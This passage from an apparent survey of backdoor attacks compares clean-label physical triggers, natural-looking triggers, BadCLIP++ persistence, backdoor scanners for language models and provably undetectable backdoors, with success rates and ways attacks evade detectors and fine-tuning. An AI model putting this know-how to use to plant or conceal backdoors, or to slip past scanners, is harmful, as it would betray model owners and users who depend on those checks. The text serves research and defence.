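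A defence's success against one attack is weak evidence that it will work against another. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) uses AI agents to generate attacks, and none of the defences it tested fully suppressed them. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning under the same conditions, and found that defences built for one phase rarely worked on attacks from another. *Backdoor Collapse*, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* and *Critical-CoT* all appeared before Zhan and colleagues' method for helping backdoors survive further training, so these three papers' results don't cover it.

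Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken a chat model's safety training. An owner who keeps fine-tuning a suspect model to try to remove a backdoor may therefore make it refuse fewer harmful requests. The owner needs to repeat the safety tests afterward.

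## Conflicts between the three requirements

Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. Fainter triggers are easier to hide in training data but easier for a camera to destroy, and a backdoor strong enough to survive fine-tuning may be easier to find in the finished model. Each trade-off depends on assumptions, and experiments contradict some of those assumptions, so some of the trade-offs may be avoidable.

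### Hidden data and triggers that survive a camera

The argument for the best-known conflict runs as follows:

1. A trigger has to be large or distinctive to survive a camera.
2. The training images have to contain the trigger, or the model won't learn it.
3. People can see a large or distinctive trigger in those images, and it makes them suspicious.
4. So an attacker can't hide the training data and also use a trigger that survives a camera.

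The claim about size mostly holds. Cameras tend to destroy faint patterns. Sunglasses and bandanas worked well in Wenger and colleagues' photographs, although the poisoning ratios were 15 to 25%. The main exceptions are unusual triggers such as Guo, Zhong and colleagues' camera fingerprint.

The other two premises are weaker. A model can learn a trigger from images that don't visibly contain it, and a visible object doesn't have to look out of place.

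### Training images that never show the trigger

The Narcissus video left open whether an attack can combine correct labels with a physical trigger, because its training images contained a visible patch. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2026), Dao, Doan and Wong planted backdoors triggered by real objects, using correctly labelled training images that did not show those objects.

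In one of their experiments, cats photographed with a tennis ball should be classified as koalas. The attacker has photographs of such cats but never submits them. Instead, an algorithm slightly changes the pixels of some koala photographs, so that training on them pushes the network's weights in the same direction as training on the cats labelled "koala" would. The most successful version, gradient matching, minimises

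$$A = 1 - \frac{g_p^\top g_b}{\|g_p\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

Here $g_p$ is the gradient of the loss on the altered koalas, and $g_b$ is the gradient of a loss that is low when the network classifies the cats with tennis balls as koalas. $A$ is 0 when the gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack matches the latent representations of individual images rather than gradients. When Dao and colleagues ran it with the tennis ball as the trigger, its attack success rate (ASR) was 1.1%, compared with 74.2% for gradient matching.

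The experiments used 9,790 photographs of ten volunteers wearing seven objects, and 1,406 photographs of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. The victim fine-tuned every layer of a pretrained network on the poisoned data. The table compares gradient matching with two attacks that use wrong labels.

| Trigger | Altered images | Share of training data | ASR, gradient matching | ASR, mislabelled photographs of the real object | ASR, mislabelled images with a pasted object |
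|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 30 | 0.29% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 17.3% |
| Fake beard | 26 | 0.26% | 100% | 100% | 59.5% |
| Tennis ball | 27 | 0.23% | 75.3% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Phone | 30 | 0.24% | 61.5% | 56.4% | 1.2% |

Keeping the labels correct barely hindered the attacker here, and clean accuracy fell by less than 2%. The attack also used far fewer images than Wenger and colleagues needed. One reason may be that each backdoor only has to work for one person or one kind of animal.

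The success rates are probably somewhat too high. The researchers used half of the trigger photographs to compute the pixel changes and then measured the attack's success rate on all of them, so half of the test photographs had already shaped the poisoned data. They also tested only one randomly chosen pair of classes for each trigger.

The attacker also has to know the victim's network architecture. Images prepared with one architecture gave an ASR of 81.5% when the victim used the same architecture and at most 0.4% when it used any of three others. Preparing the images with all four architectures raised the ASR to between 87% and 94% on three of them and 37% on the fourth. But the victim's architecture was always among the four, so this doesn't show that the attack works on an unknown one.

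### The price of faint changes

Dao and colleagues also varied how many koala photographs they altered and how much any pixel could change, on a scale of 255 levels. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for the tennis ball.

| Share of target class altered | At most 4 levels | At most 16 levels | At most 48 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 12.2% | 16.5% | 36.5% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 64.6% | 78.3% |
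| 30% | 82.4% | 93.2% | 87.1% |

An attacker can make up for fainter changes by altering more images. Changing 30% of the koala images by at most 4 levels worked better than changing 10% of them by up to 48. But an attacker who makes only faint changes to few images gets an ASR of 12%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found, when measuring resistance, that stealthier triggers needed more poisoned samples.

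An earlier version of the study, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), describes a trade-off between how well the images pass as normal and how well the attack works. Raising the cap from 8 to 16 levels increased the attack success rate for sunglasses from 0% to 99.4% for one pair of people and from 22% to 98% for another, but the altered images had visible speckle at the higher levels.

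Part of this trade-off came from the algorithm. A strict cap lets the algorithm push many pixels to the limit, including in smooth areas where speckle is easy to see. Dao and colleagues replaced the cap with a penalty on large changes and on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. In a test at 8 levels, the ASR rose from 52% to 98%, and the signal-to-noise ratio improved from 29.8 to 36.9 decibels. The attack became less visible by this measure, but the measure is a poor guide to what people notice, as the comparison between blended and sample-specific triggers showed.

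The 2026 paper's near-perfect results for faces, 99% and 100%, come from the strict cap at 16 levels. According to the paper, this cap often leaves noticeable noise in pictures of faces, so those results are not for the best-hidden version of the attack. For the tennis ball and the phone, the researchers also tested the smoother version, and its attack success rate was about as high as with the cap.

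The training images still contain traces of the trigger. Magnifying the pixel changes revealed the outline of sunglasses or a beard, and several ball-like shapes in a picture of a koala. The model needs some information about the trigger to learn it, but that information can be too faint for a person to recognise.

A statistical detector may still find a faint alteration. In one face-recognition test, Dao and colleagues found that spectral signatures removed 97% of the altered images and about 20% of the clean ones, which lowered the attack success rate from 99.7% to 0%. SPECTRE removed 73% of the altered images, but the success rate didn't change. These percentages are consistent with a total of 37 altered images, so the ten or so that SPECTRE missed were enough to keep the backdoor working.

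Backdoors can also activate by accident. When the attacker's accomplice wore objects resembling the fake beard, the backdoor activated 51% of the time, compared with 0.7% for objects resembling the sunglasses. Other people wearing the real trigger activated the backdoors in 12.5% and 13.9% of photographs. Adding a term to the attacker's objective cut these two rates to 3.9% and 2.5% without lowering the attack success rate, but it barely changed the rate for objects resembling the beard.

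### A visible trigger that looks natural

*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes VSSC, an attack whose trigger is visible but meant to look unsuspicious. A language model suggests objects that would look normal beside every class in the dataset, such as a red flower or a harness in photographs of dogs. An image generator then adds the object to each picture with suitable size, position and lighting. A third model rejects pictures where the object is missing or looks wrong.

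To test the result, Wang and colleagues asked 40 people to tell ten pictures with a generated harness from ten with a real one. They mistook 58.5% of the generated harnesses for real and 44% of the real ones for generated. These error rates add up to 102.5%, close to the 100% expected from random guessing, so the participants couldn't tell the difference. For warped images in the same study, the rates added up to 71%. The test covered only one kind of object and ten edited pictures, and a harness on a dog is an easy case. Wang and colleagues concede that a red flower can look unrealistic on some vehicles.

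The camera tests used 100 photographs with each real object. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was 59% to 68% with real objects, compared with 90% to 97% with digitally added ones. With 30% poisoned, the rate with real objects was 81% to 100%. In object detection, a real lemon or beach ball made the detector miss objects at least 97% of the time, at poisoning ratios of 10% and 20%.

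The pictures may pass inspection, but their labels are wrong. A poisoning ratio of 5% adds about 975 pictures of other breeds to the 1,300 genuine pictures in the target class, Maltese dogs. A dog owner would notice this, though someone who knows nothing about breeds might not. The problem is much worse in the face experiment, where a bandana reached a physical ASR of 92% with 1% of the data poisoned. That 1% is about 5,000 photographs, all labelled as one person. The collection averages 47 photographs per person, so about 99% of the pictures under that name would show somebody else.

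An attacker could fix the labels by photographing members of the target class with the object. Dao and colleagues tried this as a baseline, adding correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing the trigger, and the ASR was 0% for both sunglasses and the fake beard. In the 2024 experiments, the same method reached 81.5% for one pair of people, which Dao and colleagues think was because the target person already wore similar glasses in some of the clean photographs. An attacker could look for such coincidences but can't rely on finding one.

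Hidden data and a physical trigger are therefore compatible, but gradient matching requires knowledge of the victim's network, and VSSC requires someone to accept hundreds of wrong labels.

### Hidden data and persistence

The second alleged conflict is that the better an attacker hides the poisoned data, the less of the backdoor survives later training. Attackers hide the data by using fewer samples, fainter triggers or less obviously wrong labels. The argument is that these choices weaken the association the model learns between the trigger and the attacker's output, and that later training erases weak associations sooner.

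Several studies support one premise or the other. Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks hid the poisoned samples from detectors but lowered the attack success rate, and Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors in coding agents survived fine-tuning better. This evidence is only suggestive, because Qi and colleagues didn't test whether the hidden backdoors survived later clean training, and Zhan and colleagues varied the strength of the backdoor in the model but not how well the data were hidden.

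*BadCLIP++* (February 2026) provides more direct evidence. The attack poisons CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so that it matches pictures containing a small QR-like pattern with descriptions of bananas. The researchers poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 captioned images, or 0.3%. An earlier version, BadCLIP, replaced each poisoned image's caption with one about a banana. The new version inserts a banana phrase into the original caption, so most of the text still fits the picture.

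The table shows how the attack success rate (ASR) changed as the researchers added parts of the new attack. CleanCLIP is a form of fine-tuning meant to disable backdoors in CLIP.

| Version of the attack | ASR at first | After ordinary fine-tuning | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption replaced | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% |
| Phrase inserted into the original caption | 63.2% | 51.4% | 24.0% |
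| Same, with an optimised trigger and selected images | 98.9% | 93.4% | 81.1% |
| Same, with control of training | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

As expected, making the captions more natural weakened the backdoor and also made it less persistent. After CleanCLIP, the attack with replaced captions kept 91% of its original attack success rate, while the one with inserted phrases kept 38%.

The other rows show that the attacker can compensate. A better trigger and carefully chosen images restored almost all of the initial ASR and the survival rate under ordinary fine-tuning, and neither requires control of training. CleanCLIP still removed more of this backdoor than of the one with replaced captions. Only an attacker who also controlled training avoided the loss completely.

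The same study varied the number of poisoned images in a test of watermarking, where a model's owner plants a backdoor to recognise stolen copies. At a poisoning ratio of 0.2%, CleanCLIP reduced the watermark's detection rate from 90.3% to 82.3%. The rate fell by 1.4 points at a ratio of 0.3%, and by less than 0.1 points at 1%. The watermark was less persistent with fewer poisoned images, but the test measured how reliably the owner could recognise the model, not ASR. Both comparisons come from one study of one family of models.

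Other results fit the argument less well. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived two stages of later training when poisoned text made up only 0.001% of the pretraining data. More poisoned text might have made the backdoor even stronger.

A more natural-looking trigger can sometimes make a backdoor harder to remove. Wang and colleagues applied fine-pruning to networks trained on dog pictures with a 5% poisoning ratio. The attack success rate fell from 99.6% to 6.1% for an ordinary patch, from 89.7% to 26.5% for a harness, and from 95.7% to 18.4% for a red flower. ANP, another pruning method, reduced the rate to 0% for the patch and 60% for the harness. The natural triggers may have survived better because the network also uses the features of a harness or a flower for its ordinary task, which makes them harder to prune. The tests used digitally added objects, and pruning lowered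 clean accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points.

Gradient matching may be less durable. Dao and colleagues tested 15 defences and found that neural attention distillation worked well. This repair method fine-tunes the suspect network on clean data, guided by another copy of the network. To show that the hidden data made the backdoor easier to remove, researchers would need to compare this backdoor with an equally successful one planted with wrong labels.

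### Persistence and concealment in the finished model

A defender who never sees the training data may still inspect the model. The third argument concerns this defender:

1. Later training erases weak backdoors, so a persistent backdoor has to be strong.
2. A strong backdoor leaves traces in the model's weights or behaviour.
3. An inspector can find those traces.
4. So a persistent backdoor can't stay hidden in the finished model.

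In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that looks for three such traces in language models. First, models tend to memorise some of their poisoned samples, and suitable prompts can extract parts of them, sometimes including the trigger. Second, the models show an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token affects the processing of the others. Third, approximate triggers often work too, so the scanner can test candidate phrases from the memorised text without recovering the exact trigger.

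A backdoor's tolerance for approximate triggers may create another conflict. Training on varied views of a physical trigger should also make it easier for a defender to find something close enough to activate the backdoor. This is a conjecture until someone tests scanners on backdoors with different degrees of tolerance.

Some backdoors leave less for this scanner to find. Wen and colleagues' text-length trigger has no phrase to recover, and an attacker plants Lazarus by editing the model's weights, so there are no poisoned samples for the model to memorise. The scanner also needs access to the model's internal activations, which customers of an online service don't usually have.

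The second premise implies that stronger backdoors should be easier to find. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan et al., 2024) tested this by varying how intensely models were trained on poisoned data. Backdoors trained either more gently or more aggressively than the default were considerably harder for existing detectors to find. An attacker who trains more aggressively may therefore make a backdoor both stronger and harder to detect, at least for these detectors. The result covers only detection, so it doesn't establish that aggressively trained backdoors would also survive fine-tuning best.

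The premise has better support in image models. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), Xu and colleagues examined 12 attacks and 17 defences. Many of the attacks were designed to hide the trigger in the image or the poisoned samples in the latent space, but they still produced neurons prominently linked to the backdoor. Defences that examined the network's weights could use those neurons to weaken the backdoor.

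Xu and colleagues then built an attack, Grond, that limits these weight changes while planting the backdoor. It did better against the defences they tested than the 12 earlier attacks did. The traces are therefore common but not inevitable, at least when the attacker trains the model.

### A proof that traces are not inevitable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to prove that some backdoors are undetectable to anyone with realistic computing power. It gives two constructions, which hide the backdoor from different kinds of inspectors.

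The first works with any model. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a string that only someone with a secret key can produce. The attacker can then change an input slightly so that it carries a valid signature, and the model gives the output the attacker chose. An inspector who can only send inputs and read the answers can't find any input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Finding one would require forging a signature, which the proof assumes is infeasible.

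The second protects against an inspector who can also read all the weights and the training data. It applies only to certain simple models that rely on random numbers, such as those using random Fourier features. The attacker draws the numbers from a secretly altered distribution and otherwise trains the model as usual. To distinguish these numbers from ones drawn from the unaltered distribution, an inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

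Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make a backdoor persist through later training. Their method converts any neural network into a somewhat larger one that gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every weight. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then leaves the weights unchanged, so the backdoor survives any number of steps.

This shows that a persistent backdoor can be undetectable, at least to an inspector who can only query the model. The conversion doesn't change the model's answers, so querying it reveals nothing new. The guarantee that a backdoor is undetectable even to someone who reads the weights is a separate result for particular models, and it doesn't automatically carry over to the converted network.

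The construction would also be awkward to use. An owner who tried to fine-tune the converted network would find that it learned nothing, which is suspicious. The proof covers gradient descent but not other changes, such as pruning. A digital signature is also exact, so the small errors a camera introduces would normally invalidate it. The attack that comes closest to perfect concealment would therefore fail the requirement of trigger robustness.

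All of this applies to an attacker who trains or supplies the model. Someone who only contributes data can't choose the network's random numbers, add a signature check or rebuild the network so that its gradients vanish.

### Did BadCLIP++ meet all three requirements?

*BadCLIP++* claims that its attack is stealthy, persistent and effective in the physical world, which makes it the most direct challenge to all three arguments. Its main results, which were not all obtained under the same conditions, are attack success rates of 99.99%, at least 96.3% after four kinds of fine-tuning, and 65.03% in physical tests.

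The persistence results are strong, but they come from the version in which the attacker controls training. Persistence was also lower when the task changed. With the model frozen and a new classifier trained on its latent representations, the attack success rate was 87.4% on ImageNet and 47.8% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 rate was still far above the older BadCLIP's 8.1%.

The claim that the attack is stealthy is better supported for the finished model than for the training data. Three scanners flagged 10%, 30% and 20% of the backdoored models, compared with 0%, 10% and 10% of clean ones. But two of three data filters caught 68% and 58% of the poisoned pairs, and one of these also flagged 29% of clean pairs. The third caught only 0.3% and flagged half of the clean pairs. The most successful filter would leave about 470 of the 1,500 poisoned pairs, or about 0.1% of the dataset. That is half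 the lowest ratio in the watermarking test, and the signal was already less persistent at that lowest ratio.

In front of a camera, the attack succeeded 65% of the time, about a third less than its digital success rate, while none of its rivals exceeded 18%. The main results don't break this single figure down by object, distance or angle, so they don't show how widely it applies. They also don't include a physical test after fine-tuning, so the 65% and the 99.99% measured after fine-tuning don't together show that a printed trigger still works on a model that someone else has fine-tuned.

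The attack's design gives one good reason to doubt that persistence and concealment must conflict, because the same property should help with both. The attack pulls the latent representations of triggered images close together and towards those of real bananas, which should make poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones. The researchers also prove that, if the triggered and clean representations are close enough, a small step of clean training doesn't weaken the backdoor, apart from effects of the loss function's curvature. The proof assumes that fine-tuning stays within a small region around the original weights, so it offers little evidence about long training on a different task.

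### The evidence compared

| Alleged conflict | Evidence for it | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden data and a trigger that survives a camera | Direct: gradient matching loses most of its ASR when the altered images are both few and faint. Worn objects needed poisoning ratios of 15–25% in Wenger and colleagues' tests. | Dao and colleagues used 26 to 30 correctly labelled images that don't visibly show the object, but had to know the network's architecture. Wang and colleagues used natural-looking objects, but with wrong labels. |
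| Hidden data and persistence | Direct but narrow: in *BadCLIP++*, natural captions and lower poisoning ratios left a less persistent signal. Suggestive: stronger backdoors survived better in Zhan and colleagues' agents. | Control of training removed the loss in *BadCLIP++*. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived at 0.001% of pretraining text. Natural-looking objects survived pruning better than a patch. |
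| Persistence and concealment in the finished model | Suggestive: Microsoft's scanner finds memorised poison and unusual attention, and Xu and colleagues found prominent backdoor neurons. Neither result ties the traces to persistence. | More aggressive training made detection harder in Yan and colleagues' tests. Grond reduces the traces in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors are undetectable, given control of training. |
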